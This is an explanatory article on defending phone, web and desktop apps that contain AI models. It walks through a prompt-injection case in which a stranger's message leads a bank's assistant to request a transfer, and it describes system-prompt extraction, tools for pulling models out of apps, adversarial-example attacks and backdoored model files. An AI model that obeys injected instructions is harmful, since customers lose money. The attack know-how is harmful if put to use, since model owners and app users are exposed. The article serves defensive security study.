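# Security of smartphone, web and desktop applications that contain AI models

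## How does a learned model change what an application must defend?

Many phone, web and desktop applications now contain a learned model, a component whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than rules written by a programmer. A bank's app may use one to compare a selfie with the photograph on file, and a mail program may use one to summarise a long thread. Such an application needs the usual protections and must also defend against attacks that involve the model. An attacker may copy the model out of the app, or build an imitation by querying it many times. If the model reads text, an attacker may also write text that steers what the application does.

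A model's weights are the numbers fitted during training, and inference means running the trained model on a new input to get an answer. *SoK*, a survey of AI that runs on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), reports that a model file also contains the network's structure, its operations, the expected shapes of input and output, and extras such as labels and vocabularies. A phone needs little else to run the model, so anyone with a readable copy of the file has nearly everything needed to run it too.

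A large language model (LLM) is a learned model that takes text, and often images, and produces text one piece, or token, at a time. Its prompt is everything it receives for one answer: the developer's instructions (the system prompt, which users normally do not see), the user's own words, and any content the application has fetched. Many applications also give the model tools, which are functions it can request, such as sending an email. *Function Calling and Tool Schemas*, a page of Aalto University course material, describes how this works. The application sends the model a list of tools with their names, descriptions and parameters, and the model may reply with a request for one of them. The application then checks the request, runs the function and passes the result back. Because ordinary code, not the model, carries out an action such as moving money, a developer can add checks between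 the request and the action. An assistant is an LLM that uses tools to act for a user inside an application.

The model's location determines who has direct access to it. If the model is inside the app, the user's device stores the weights and runs inference. Huang and colleagues say this improves privacy, shortens delays and lets the model work without a network. If the model is on a server, the developer keeps the weights, and the app only sends inputs and shows answers. An application can also combine a small model on the phone for a quick private task with a large one on the server for conversation. Some web pages likewise download a model into the browser, while others only send text to one on a server.

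### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states what an application must protect, from whom, and what that attacker can do. According to *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which advises people who write internet standards, a threat model names the threats that worry the designers and explicitly rules out others, since an attacker with enough determination and resources can break nearly any system.

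OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on application security, describes assets as whatever would interest an attacker, such as a bank's money, account records and passwords. An application that contains a learned model must also protect the model's weights, which may have been expensive to train, and its system prompt. In its guidance on threat modelling for AI systems, Microsoft adds less tangible assets, such as users' trust in the system's output, and warns that teams often under-protect them.

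A description of an attacker needs to include what they can do as well as who they are. The same person could do very different things to a model if they held its weights than if they could only type questions to it. Attackers use these capabilities against the application at its trust boundaries. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines a trust boundary as a line between areas that deserve different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network, or two separate processes on one computer. Requests that cross a boundary often need authentication (checking who is asking) and authorization (checking whether they are allowed), and the receiving side may have to validate the data. In an application with an LLM, one such boundary runs through the code that assembles the prompt, which is easy to miss because it looks like string handling on a diagram.

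### Four assumptions under strain

Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security in applications with LLMs, remark that earlier surveys of web security generally took deterministic processing and clear trust boundaries for granted. Spelled out further, conventional application security works from four assumptions:

- a program can keep instructions and data apart;
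- the same input gives the same behaviour;
- a flaw has a place in the code, and a patch;
- developers do not ship secrets to the client, the part of the application that runs on the user's machine.

Ordinary software never met these perfectly. It met them well enough for developers to build working defences on them.

In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a field such as a search box, and the database runs it as part of a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs have no equivalent protection because they only predict the next token from all the text so far. This leaves them open to prompt injection, in which text makes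 an LLM follow an attacker's instructions. Developers can mark untrusted passages, and training can make a model favour the developer's instructions, but according to the post these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed.

This problem arises in models that take instructions. A face matcher treats an image only as data and has no instructions for it to override. It can still give the wrong score to an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly to fool it.

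The assumption of repeatable behaviour holds only partly. An LLM assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable token. However, Anthropic's documentation warns that results are not fully deterministic even at 0.0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this remaining variation to server load. A server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a different total. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> as 0, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>)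 as 0.1.

The same article explains how to arrange the arithmetic so that batch size makes no difference, so developers can remove this source of variation if they accept slower responses. Cohere, a company that hosts models, lets developers set a seed so that the random draws repeat, though it cautions that updates to the model may invalidate the seed. Repeatability would give a defender only limited help, because a model that always answers one sentence in the same way may answer a paraphrase differently, and the attacker chooses the wording. Rare failures also matter at scale, and a single test run is unlikely to reveal them. Microsoft points out that behaviour which occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global service.

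A learned model is harder to patch than conventional code. When conventional code has a hole, an engineer can usually find the faulty lines, change them and ship an update. A model's misjudgement comes from a very large number of weights acting together, and retraining to correct one answer may disturb others. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as SQL injection was. Conventional engineers could expect to close each particular hole once they had found it. Microsoft goes further and says that traditional threat modelling assumes risks can be fully mitigated, while threat modelling for AI aims to limit the damage. That seems too generous to the old practice, since Rescorla and Korver were already writing in 2003 that almost anything falls to a determined attacker.

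Singh and colleagues compared OWASP's ten leading risks for LLM applications with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, and found counterparts for nine of them. Prompt injection has its own entry. The only risk without a counterpart was misinformation, which they attribute to how models generate text rather than to a flaw in the implementation.

Rescorla and Korver describe the classic internet threat model as one in which the computers at both ends are sound and the attacker controls the network between them. An on-device model reverses this, because the developer puts the weights on a machine that the attacker may own, and the network hardly matters. Encrypting the file only delays the attacker, since the weights must at some point be in a usable form for inference. A server-hosted model keeps its weights on the server but has a smaller leak in the system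 prompt, which a user may be able to extract through conversation. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, advise developers to treat prompts as configuration that others may recover, and never as secure storage. Leaking a prompt that holds only general guidance may matter little, but leaking one that contains a password is more serious.

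### What a model leaves unchanged

Adding a model to an application does not change how authorization works. The server must still check that the customer may see the requested account, whether the request comes from a button or a model's tool call. If the check is missing, an LLM gives an attacker a more convenient way to discover this, but the flaw and its fix are the same as in an application without a model.

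Memory safety also remains important. The software that loads a model file and decodes a photograph is ordinary code, and a malformed file that makes it write outside its allotted memory exploits an ordinary bug that developers can locate and patch. Similarly, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang class SQL injection as a classical vulnerability, and cover it only when an LLM writes the query or when untrusted database content enters a prompt.

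Encrypted transport still stops an eavesdropper from reading a customer's conversation and an attacker on the network from swapping the model during an update. It doesn't verify that the content is honest, so a hostile message can still arrive over an encrypted connection.

### Four attackers

The device's owner can copy the installed app's files and run the app under tools that watch its memory. Most owners are honest, but an attacker can get the same access to a bank's app by installing it on a spare phone. Huang and colleagues rate attacks on the stored model as often more practical than attacks that need control of a victim's inputs, because the attacker can work on their own installation for as long as they like.

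An attacker using the chat box sees only the model's answers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang assume that this attacker may know which public family the model belongs to, but has neither its weights nor the hidden prompt. A patient attacker can send many queries and adjust each one based on the last reply.

An attacker can get text into the model's prompt without ever opening the application, by putting it in an email, web page, PDF or support ticket that the application reads. This attacker usually cannot see the reply, but does not need an account, a password or the victim's phone.

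An attack might come from another program on the same machine, such as malware on a phone or a browser extension with permission to read pages. How much that program can do depends on how well the operating system or browser keeps programs apart. Huang and colleagues consider it a much stronger assumption that an attacker can spy on another user's live inference than that attackers can watch their own.

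One attacker can have more than one of these roles. For example, a fraudster can study the model on a spare phone they own, then use what they learned in a message to someone else. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also list insiders and people who tamper with training data or the supply of model files. The bank described below trusts its staff and suppliers, so it treats those attackers as out of scope.

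### A banking app, worked through

Suppose a bank offers a phone app, a chat assistant and a web dashboard. Before a large payment, a model on the phone compares the customer's face with a stored photograph, and the app reports "match" or "no match" to the bank's server. The assistant is an LLM on that server. It reads the customer's incoming messages, answers questions about accounts, and has a tool that starts transfers. The dashboard shows transactions and the assistant's summaries of the messages.

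When a bank's app runs its face check on the phone, anyone who installs the app can copy the model's weights, and the bank loses exclusive use of its model. A worse attack requires no skill with models. A fraudster with a stolen password installs the app on their own phone and alters it to report a match without checking a face. If the server accepts that report as proof, the attack works however accurate the model is. The flaw is that the server trusts a result the phone can fake, and an app that checked a PIN locally would have the same flaw.

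A customer might ask the assistant in chat for a neighbour's balance. If the account tool accepts any account number the model supplies, it will return that balance. If the tool is authorized to read only the logged-in customer's accounts, the request will fail, however persuasive the prompt.

A server's permission check can pass even when the customer never asked for the action. Suppose a stranger sends a bank customer a message containing instructions to start a transfer, and the customer asks the app's assistant what is new. The assistant reads the message, follows the instructions and requests the transfer. The server's check passes because the session is genuine and the customer is allowed to pay from this account. Security engineers call the assistant in this case a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate powers that someone without those powers tricks it into using. David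 C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies and assesses the risk by supposing that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, which here includes the tool for requesting transfers.

The same message can also do harm through the dashboard. If the page treats the assistant's summary as web code instead of plain text, a script that the stranger got into the summary runs in the customer's browser. Web developers have long known how to prevent that, but they have no comparable way to guarantee that the summary is true.

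| Asset | Who can attack it | Boundary that fails | Assumption under strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the face check | The device's owner | Between the bank's systems and the installed app | No secrets on the client |
| Honesty of the "match" report | The owner of a phone, with a stolen password | Between phone and server | None; servers could never trust a client's word |
| Accuracy of the face check | The device's owner, with an altered photograph | Between camera and model | A flaw has a patch |
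| Face images in the phone's memory | Another program on the phone | Between programs, which the operating system enforces | None |
| System prompt | The person at the chat box | Between the assistant's prompt and its reply | No secrets on the client |
| Other customers' records | The person at the chat box | Between tool request and account database | None; this is missing authorization |
| The customer's money | The author of a message | Between message and prompt, then between tool request and transfer service | Instructions and data stay apart |
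| The customer's dashboard session | The author of a message; a browser extension | Between model output and web page; between extension and page | None, if the page treats the summary as plain text |
| Truth of the summary | The author of a message | Between message and prompt | Instructions and data stay apart; a flaw has a patch |

A competent security team already knows how to handle four of the nine rows, and a bank that skipped them to worry about its LLM would be making a mistake. For the rest, Microsoft advises ranking them by severity and using likelihood only to choose the response. The transfer tool comes first under that rule. An attacker needs only a way to send a message, and the loss falls on a customer who only asked what was in the inbox.

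## How are models taken out of the apps that ship them?

An attacker with the bank's app on a spare phone can start by looking for the face-check model among the app's files. If the developer has encrypted the file, the attacker can run the app and wait for it to decrypt the model. Some phones can keep even the decrypted model inside protected hardware, so the attacker has to rely on indirect signs such as power use, which usually reveal much less. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes this progression using an imaginary health app, whose attacker tries a harder method only after the developer blocks an easier one.

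### Finding the model file

Developers normally compile a program into machine instructions, which are slow to reverse-engineer. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains why models are easier to steal. A model is stored as a data file, which a separate library, the inference engine, reads and runs. Few companies write their own engine, because tuning one for every common chip is expensive, and most popular engines are open source. An attacker can therefore copy the model file and run it on a free copy of the same engine.

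An Android app is distributed as a compressed archive, which standard tools can unpack. The attacker then looks for file extensions used for models, such as .tflite for LiteRT (Google's engine, formerly TensorFlow Lite), .pte for PyTorch's ExecuTorch and .mlmodel for Apple's Core ML. If the developer has renamed the file, its contents may still identify it. A LiteRT file has the letters "TFL3" near the start, and Guyomard and colleagues used that marker to find the model in SafetyCore, an Android system service from Google that checks pictures for nudity, without having to run the service.

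In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) built ModelXRay to carry out this search on tens of thousands of Android apps. They could not rely on filenames alone, because 24 of the 100 apps with models that they checked by hand followed no clear naming convention. ModelXRay therefore also checks folder names and searches the app's compiled libraries for words such as "LSTM" and "CNN", which name common network designs and suggest that an engine is present. It ignores files below 8 KB and files with unlikely endings such as .jpg.

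ModelXRay checks whether a model file is encrypted by calculating its entropy, a measure of how evenly the file uses the 256 possible values of a byte. If value *i* makes up a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the file, the entropy is −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*. It ranges from 0, for a file that repeats a single value, to 8, for a file that uses every value equally often. Good encryption makes a file look random, which puts its entropy very close to 8. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and Sun and colleagues set the threshold for encryption at 7.99. Compressed files can also score high, so the tool rules those out by file type.

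ModelXRay's counts are approximate because it misses some apps that contain models and flags some that don't. It missed 30 of the 219 apps that the researchers knew to contain models, because those apps used engines whose keywords it lacked, but it raised no false alarms in that test. Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) later ran it on their own set of apps in *DeMistify* and found that it wrongly flagged 13.8% of those without a model. One cause was the ordinary programming name "PatternNode", which contains "rnn", the abbreviation of another network design.

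Some developers compile the model into program code, so there is no separate model file to find. The compiler merges neighbouring layers, which hinders conventional reverse engineering. Huang and colleagues describe REDLC, a tool that identifies the operations in the compiled code and rebuilds a model that an attacker can train further. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a systematic review, reconstruction methods that use machine learning can recover compiled models almost perfectly.

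### Reading the decrypted model from memory

Encryption only delays the attacker, because the app must obtain the key, decrypt the model and place usable weights in memory before the face check can run. The attacker can take control of the operating system on a spare phone and inspect an ordinary app's memory. Some apps download the model each time and never store it on the phone, but Guyomard and colleagues point out that this also fails, because the engine still has to load the model into memory. Most engines are open source, so an attacker can find out which function loads the model.

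Sun and colleagues automated the attack in a second tool, ModelXtractor, which uses Frida, a popular program for inserting code into running apps. Once the app has loaded its inference engine, ModelXtractor monitors the functions that release memory, because a block used to hold a decrypted model contains the whole model by the time the app releases it. The tool copies sufficiently large blocks as the app releases them and checks each for signs of a model, such as the layer names "conv1" and "relu". If a vendor's private format has no recognisable signs, the tool looks for a block exactly as large as the encrypted file, since programmers nearly always reserve that much space for the decrypted copy. If these checks fail, it can copy the app's entire working memory or intercept the functions that load and decrypt models.

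Sun and colleagues picked 82 apps for this test but could trigger the model in only 29. Many of the others were banking and loan apps that required a local bank account, or a phone number from a region where the researchers had none. They extracted models from 18 of the 29, or 62% (their paper reports 66%, which does not match its counts). Vendors sell the same model to many developers, so these 18 successes exposed models in 347 apps. The researchers deliberately kept the attack simple, so a more patient attacker might succeed with some of the 11 failures. A local attacker would also already have the bank account that some of the untested apps required.

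Extra encryption did not prevent extraction in the cases examined closely. One loan app encrypted each model and then the archive that held them, but ModelXtractor captured decrypted models from memory. Another app contained a commercial text-recognition component that ran its model in an embedded browser, using encrypted JavaScript. ModelXtractor's usual method missed this model, but a copy of the app's working memory contained it, including its weights.

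Memory extraction sometimes fails. *THEMIS* (2025), a study of how owners could watermark their models, reports two obstacles from trying it on several apps with encrypted models. Some of the captured models lacked the description of how to prepare an input and interpret the output, which made them unusable under standard conditions. Other apps used unfamiliar decryption functions, so the model never appeared in the memory blocks being monitored. Huang and colleagues likewise name custom encryption and custom engines as the main practical difficulties.

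### Using a model without copying it

An attacker may be able to use a model without extracting its weights, because the app already contains code that prepares a picture, runs the model and returns the result. The attacker can make the app run that code on their own pictures. Ren and colleagues built DeMistify to automate this. Android developers usually write most of an app in Java and put the inference engine in a compiled library, with a few functions connecting the two. DeMistify finds these functions and traces the calls backwards to the highest-level functions that start the service. It then works out the order in which to call them and the values they expect, and writes a script that calls them on a real phone.

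This approach avoids several difficulties with memory extraction. The attacker does not need to recognise the model's format or know how to prepare its inputs, because the app handles both. The approach often gets past licence checks too. In one finance app with more than 100,000 installs, the face-recognition component verifies a licence file before it loads its model. A script that starts the component in the normal way passes this check, because the licence came with the app.

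Ren and colleagues tested DeMistify on 1,511 popular Android apps, which they had collected from Google Play as of September 2021. It succeeded on 1,250 of them, or 82.73%, and took about a minute on average to generate a script. They counted a success only when the script returned the results that the app itself would give. The rate depended heavily on how developers had stored the models:

| How the app stored its models | Apps tested | Apps reused | Success rate |
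|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted, in a standard format | 401 | 274 | 68% |
| In a custom format that common engines cannot read | 1,025 | 940 | 92% |
| Encrypted | 85 | 38 | 45% |

Ren and colleagues call DeMistify highly resilient to model protection. That is clearly true of custom formats, which the tool never has to read. The claim is less convincing for encryption, because the tool failed on more than half of the 85 apps that used it, though that is a small sample. The researchers examined 50 of the tool's failures and attributed most to the limits of their analysis software. They do not report how many of those 50 apps used encryption, so the low success rate on encrypted apps does not establish that encryption itself stopped the attack.

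Xcode, Apple's development software, can encrypt a Core ML model while it builds the app. Apple's servers store the key, and the phone downloads it when the user first opens the app. FairPlay, Apple's heavily obfuscated copy-protection system, handles both the download and the decryption. Pastuszak (2026), a security consultant, analyzed this system in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*. He found that it uses AES-128, a standard cipher, and worked out how Apple lays out the encrypted file, but he could not decrypt a model because he could not get the key out of FairPlay.

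He then attached a debugger, a tool for inspecting and controlling a running program, to an app that was using an encrypted model. By tracing Core ML's functions, he found the one the app calls to get a prediction. He called it with his own inputs, and the model returned predictions as it would have for the app. He could therefore use the model even though Apple's encryption kept him from getting its weights.

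A thief using Pastuszak's method must keep the original app running on an Apple device and send every input through it, whereas stolen weights can be put into a rival product and run on any machine. The method is therefore awkward for a business but good enough for studying how the model behaves. His article describes one demonstration and does not say how many apps he tried, so readers cannot tell from it how often the method works. It also does not establish whether a more determined attacker could collect the decrypted weights from memory, as Sun and colleagues did on Android.

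### Power use and cache timing

If hardware prevents the attacker from reading the memory or controlling the app, running the model still has measurable side effects, such as power use. Different layers do different amounts of arithmetic and fetch different amounts of data, so the phone's power use over time depends on the network's structure. Huang and colleagues describe an attack by Liu and Wang that exploits this. The attacker first records the power use of many publicly available models and trains a classifier to predict a model's structure from its recording. They then apply the classifier to a recording of the phone running the target model.

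DeepCache, another attack in their survey, uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that several programs share. The attacker's program fills part of the cache with its own data, lets the model run for a moment, and then measures how long it takes to read that data back. A slow read means the model has pushed that data out of the cache. Many such readings show which parts of memory the model uses and in what order, and from this the attacker can infer the types of layer and their settings. An attacker who has only the network's structure still needs suitable data to train it.

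Some researchers have recovered weights from timing or electromagnetic emissions. It is hard to judge how well these attacks would work outside a laboratory. Nayan and colleagues list 14 published attacks that rely on such signals or on data moving between a device's components. Only three had public code, and Nayan and colleagues reproduced two. They also found that several kinds of research methods did not always perform as well on real-world models as their papers had reported. *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels*, a survey of attacks that use power and electromagnetic measurements, also reports practical limitations and confirms them with experiments on a commercial AI chip. An attacker would have little reason to use these attacks on most phone apps, because the model is easier to reach through the file or the running app.

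### How many apps are exposed

Researchers have counted on-device models in Android apps since at least 2019, when a study by Xu and colleagues found 211 models in 16,500 apps. The first iOS study came later because Apple's closed system makes apps harder to collect and examine. Hu, Huang and colleagues (*A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, 2023) collected 2,907 apps up to September 2022. They unpacked the apps, searched for models by file extension, and kept only those that loaded and produced a prediction from random data. This left 1,883 models in 334 apps. An encrypted model would probably have failed to load and been left out of the count.

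| Study | Apps examined | Apps with on-device models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 Android apps from one US and two Chinese stores | 1,468 | 3.1% |
| Ren and colleagues | 427,471 free Android apps from Google Play | 1,511 after a manual check | 0.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | 2,907 iOS apps | 334 | 11.5% |

These shares differ mainly because the researchers chose their apps differently, so they do not show that iPhones carry far more models than Android phones. Hu and colleagues searched for apps with features such as face detection and added the iOS versions of Android apps already known to contain models. Of the 2,312 top-rated free apps in their collection, 190 (about 8%) had a model. Ren and colleagues went much deeper into Google Play and discarded apps that crashed or whose service they could not identify.

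Sun and colleagues found 1,468 apps with models, and 602 of them had no encrypted models. This is the source of the often-repeated figure that 41% of apps leave their models unprotected. That figure mostly reflects one Chinese store, 360 Mobile Assistant, which supplied 1,131 of the apps. On Google Play, about 74% of the 178 apps with models had no encryption. Counting models instead of apps also gives a higher figure, since 4,254 of the 6,522 models, or 65%, were unencrypted (the paper prints 77%).

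The share of apps found to leave models unprotected also depends on what counts as protection. Sun and colleagues counted only encryption. Ren and colleagues also counted custom formats and found that only 27% of their apps left models unprotected. If they had counted only encryption, the figure would have been 94%. Counting only encryption seems to give a figure closer to the real risk, since DeMistify succeeded on nine out of ten apps with custom formats.

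When Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors whose models they had obtained, five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and another had not realised what a leak could lead to. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models.

All three collections are at least four years old, but more recent papers still rely on them. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a study of compiled models, repeats both the 41% and DeMistify's 82.73%, though it reports the second figure as a share of models, whereas Ren and colleagues counted apps. The models also belong to an earlier period. In Sun and colleagues' sample, the most common use was liveness detection, which checks that a camera is looking at a real person. Most of the iOS models worked on images too, and their average size was 0.45 MB. These studies provide good evidence about small image models in phone apps up to 2022, but little about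 how developers protect the larger models that some apps run today.

### Language models, system services and web pages

Most apps with an LLM run it on a server because it is too large for the phone. An attacker can't take the weights from these apps but can take access to the model. In *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) examined 181 Android apps that use language models, assuming an attacker who can alter the app and its network traffic. In 127 of them, they could bypass at least one of the developer's restrictions, such as a limit on the number of questions or on the topics allowed. Some apps contact the model's provider directly and may contain the key used to bill requests to the developer's account. Anyone who extracts that key from the app can use the model at the developer's expense. In a larger test on 2,950 apps, the researchers' automated tool produced working scripts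 for unrestricted access to the models behind 120 of them.

Smaller LLMs run on phones. *FlexServe* (2026), which proposes a way to protect them, lists Llama, Phi-4, Qwen3 and Gemma as families with versions small enough for mobile apps. Anyone can download these models, so an attacker who extracts an unmodified copy gains nothing. A developer who has trained one further on private data has more to lose. *TZ-LLM* (2025), another proposal for protecting LLMs on phones, warns that a leaked model could cost its owner millions of dollars. It also claims that most apps leave their models unprotected, but it cites an earlier study of mobile apps for this and gives no count of apps with LLMs.

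A large model is also less likely to be in the app's package. An LLM with 8 billion weights takes about 8 GB at one byte per weight, so a developer may prefer to have the app download it after installation. A search of the package would then miss it. Sun and colleagues saw this with much smaller models, finding 109 apps that contained an inference engine but no model. The attacker can still look for the model among the app's downloaded files, or capture it as the engine loads it.

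The same is true of models that come with the operating system. Google Messages uses SafetyCore's nudity detector but doesn't contain a copy of it, so unpacking only Google Messages would not reveal the model. Guyomard and colleagues found it unencrypted among the files that the SafetyCore service had downloaded. An attacker who studies a shared model like this can apply what they learn to every app that relies on the service.

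When a web page downloads a model into the browser, the visitor can find the download in the browser's developer tools and save the file. If the file is encrypted, the page's scripts have to decrypt it, which leaves the weights in the browser's memory, much as they were in the text-recognition app with encrypted JavaScript. Similarly, an owner with administrator rights can usually read a desktop program's files and attach a debugger to it. These conclusions follow from how browsers and desktop systems work. The counts by Sun, Ren, Hu and their colleagues cover only phone apps, so they don't measure how many web pages or desktop programs leave their models unencrypted.

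## What can an attacker do with a copied model?

An attacker can run a copied model in a rival product, and the owner may later try to prove the theft with a watermark. The attacker can also study the copy to find inputs that the original app will get wrong, or alter it and try to get the altered version onto other people's phones.

### Why the weights make a model easy to fool

Imagine a very simple model that takes 1,000 inputs, such as the brightness of 1,000 pixels. It multiplies each input by its own weight, adds up the results, and answers "match" if the total is above zero:

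score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>1000</sub>*x*<sub>1000</sub>

Suppose the model's 1,000 weights have an average absolute value of 0.02, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1. An attacker who can read the weights raises every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.1. Each change adds an average of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 to the score, so the 1,000 changes add 2.0. A picture that scored −1.5 now scores 0.5 and passes.

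An attacker without the weights has to guess which way to change each input, and random changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.02, changing each input by 0.1 in a random direction typically moves the score by only 0.1 × 0.02 × √1000, or about 0.06, and may move it the wrong way. Knowing the signs of the weights makes changes of the same size about 30 times as effective. An attacker who can see the exact score could work out the signs by changing one input at a time. That takes about 1,000 queries for this model, but about 150,000 for a colour photograph 224 pixels square.

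In a neural network, the best direction for each pixel depends on the picture. Backpropagation, the calculation that developers use to train networks, can find all these directions in one pass. It produces the gradient, a list of how much the output would change for a small change in each input. The gradient shifts as the picture changes, so attackers usually take many small steps. A common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats this update:

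*x*<sub>new</sub> = Proj(*x* + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*)))

Here *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is, ∇*L* is its gradient, α is the size of each step, and Proj trims the total change whenever it exceeds a chosen limit.

*Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) reports that attacks with full access to a model often succeed nearly 100% of the time with very small changes to the input. A model file copied from a phone doesn't quite give that access, because engines such as LiteRT leave out backpropagation, which an app doesn't need to run its model. The attacker must either find a similar model that has gradients or rebuild the copy in software that can compute them.

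### Using a similar public model

Developers often start from a public model that already recognises general features of images. They replace its last layer and train the result on their own pictures, which is called transfer learning. Sometimes they retrain some of the earlier layers too. The finished model still has much in common with the public model, which anyone can download, so a picture that fools the public model may also fool the app.

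An attacker who correctly guesses the public model could try this without opening the app, but it does not work very well. In one of Huang and Chen's tests, on a traffic-sign model they had trained themselves, pictures made with only the public model succeeded 34% of the time. The figure was 14% on a flower model.

Their own attack, which uses the app's model file as a guide, had success rates of 78% and 48% on those models. It compares the file with public models layer by layer to find the one the developer started from, then compares the weights to see which layers the developer left unchanged. The attacker uses the app's list of labels to choose which pictures to collect from the web, then trains a two-class model on them, such as "stop sign" against "no overtaking", from the same public starting point. This new model has gradients, which the attacker uses to make pictures that will probably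 also fool the app. Success rates across all their laboratory tests ranged from 12% to 78%.

Huang and Chen then tried the attack on real apps. They collected 63,112 apps from Google Play and found LiteRT models in 394, of which 280 used only Google's standard vision models. Of the remaining 114, 53 used transfer learning, which made them suitable for the attack. It succeeded on 38, which is 71.7% of the suitable apps and about 10% of all the apps in which they found LiteRT models. It failed where an app had no list of labels, or where the task was too rare for them to find enough pictures.

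They describe three of the 38 in detail, with 50 pictures for each. The attack fooled a skin-cancer app on 47 of the 50 pictures, a traffic-sign app on 38 and a banknote reader for blind people on 28. The skin-cancer app's ordinary code was also partly at fault. A screenshot shows that the model's top answer was "Not recognized", at 66%, with melanoma second, but the app told the user "You have healthy skin". A developer could fix that by having the app ask for another photograph.

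Attacks from the research literature often must be adapted before they work on real apps. *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (2022) examined 245 models and found that existing algorithms could directly attack only 6.53% of them. The researchers raised this to 47.35%, partly by building suitable datasets and training substitute models.

The similar model can also come from another version of the same app. Hu and colleagues point out that an app's Android and iOS versions have similar functions and may share weaknesses. They used Android apps as stand-ins when attacking iOS ones.

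### Rebuilding the copy

In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024), Zhou, Gao and colleagues tried to convert 244 LiteRT models from Google Play apps into PyTorch models, which support backpropagation. They used ONNX, an open format for moving models between programs, as an intermediate step. Existing converters converted only 16 of the models, while the researchers' own tool, REOM, converted 226 (92.6%).

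Many of the difficulties come from quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its weights as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The file also records a scale *s* and a zero point *z*, and the engine recovers each weight from its stored number *q* as *s*(*q* − *z*). PyTorch cannot compute gradients through these whole numbers, so REOM calculates the weights in advance and stores them as ordinary decimals. It also replaces phone-specific operations with combinations of standard ones. For an unfamiliar operation, it tries standard operations with similar names and accepts one whose outputs nearly match the original's on 100 random inputs. The 18 models that REOM could not convert all contained an operation it could not match in this way.

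The rebuilt copies were close enough to the originals to be useful in an attack. Zhou and colleagues tested nine image classifiers and found that rebuilding changed their accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. They then used PGD on each rebuilt copy and tried the resulting pictures on the original model. For comparison, they did the same with similar public models that they had trained further for each task.

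| Size of the change | Pictures that fooled the original, using the rebuilt copy | Using a similar public model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6% to 89% (median 42%) | 0% to 5% (median 0.6%) |
| 0.1 | 15% to 96% (median 54%) | 0.2% to 20% (median 3%) |
| 1.0 | 96% to 100% (median 99.9%) | 2% to 41% (median 12%) |

The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The paper's headline result is that the success rate rose from 10.23% to 89.03% with a change a hundred times smaller. Those figures come from a single model, the easiest of the nine to fool with the smallest change. A change of that size fooled four of the others on fewer than 3% of pictures. Forcing one particular wrong answer is also harder than causing any wrong answer, and with the smallest change it worked on at most 19% of pictures for each model.

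In this experiment, rebuilding the model clearly worked better than using a similar one. Comparing the two papers is harder, because the similar-model attack did much better in Huang and Chen's tests. Huang and Chen chose the size of their changes by judging what people would not notice, whereas Zhou and colleagues set fixed limits.

A rebuilt model also needs its inputs in the right form. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an object detector that works on pictures resized to 300 by 300 pixels but gives wrong results at 256 by 256. The paper's tool, ASTM, finds where an app calls its inference engine. It traces backwards from there to the code that prepares the input and forwards to the code that interprets the output, then translates both parts into a program for an ordinary computer. It also rebuilds the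 model, working out missing settings from the shapes of each layer's inputs and outputs. The whole process took a median of 17 seconds. *TIM* (2024) describes a tool that also reconstructs both the model and the code that handles its inputs and outputs, and reports high accuracy on 100 commercial models.

Wu and colleagues also tested ASTM on 100 models, with 20 pictures for each, and judged 56 of them vulnerable. A classifier counted as vulnerable if the attack changed at least 60% of its answers. When they doubled the permitted change, the number of vulnerable models rose to 78. But 62 of the 100 models restyle or sharpen pictures, and fooling one of those produces an ugly picture, not a security failure, so 56 is a poor estimate of how many apps an attacker could usefully fool.

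### Altering the model

An attacker can also change the model. Huang and colleagues describe DeepPayload, which converts a model file into a graph of its operations, adds a branch that detects a trigger, and rebuilds the file. The trigger might be a particular mark on a traffic sign. The model works normally until the trigger appears, then gives the answer the attacker chose. MalModel, a later attack, hides malicious content among the model's weights to turn an app into malware.

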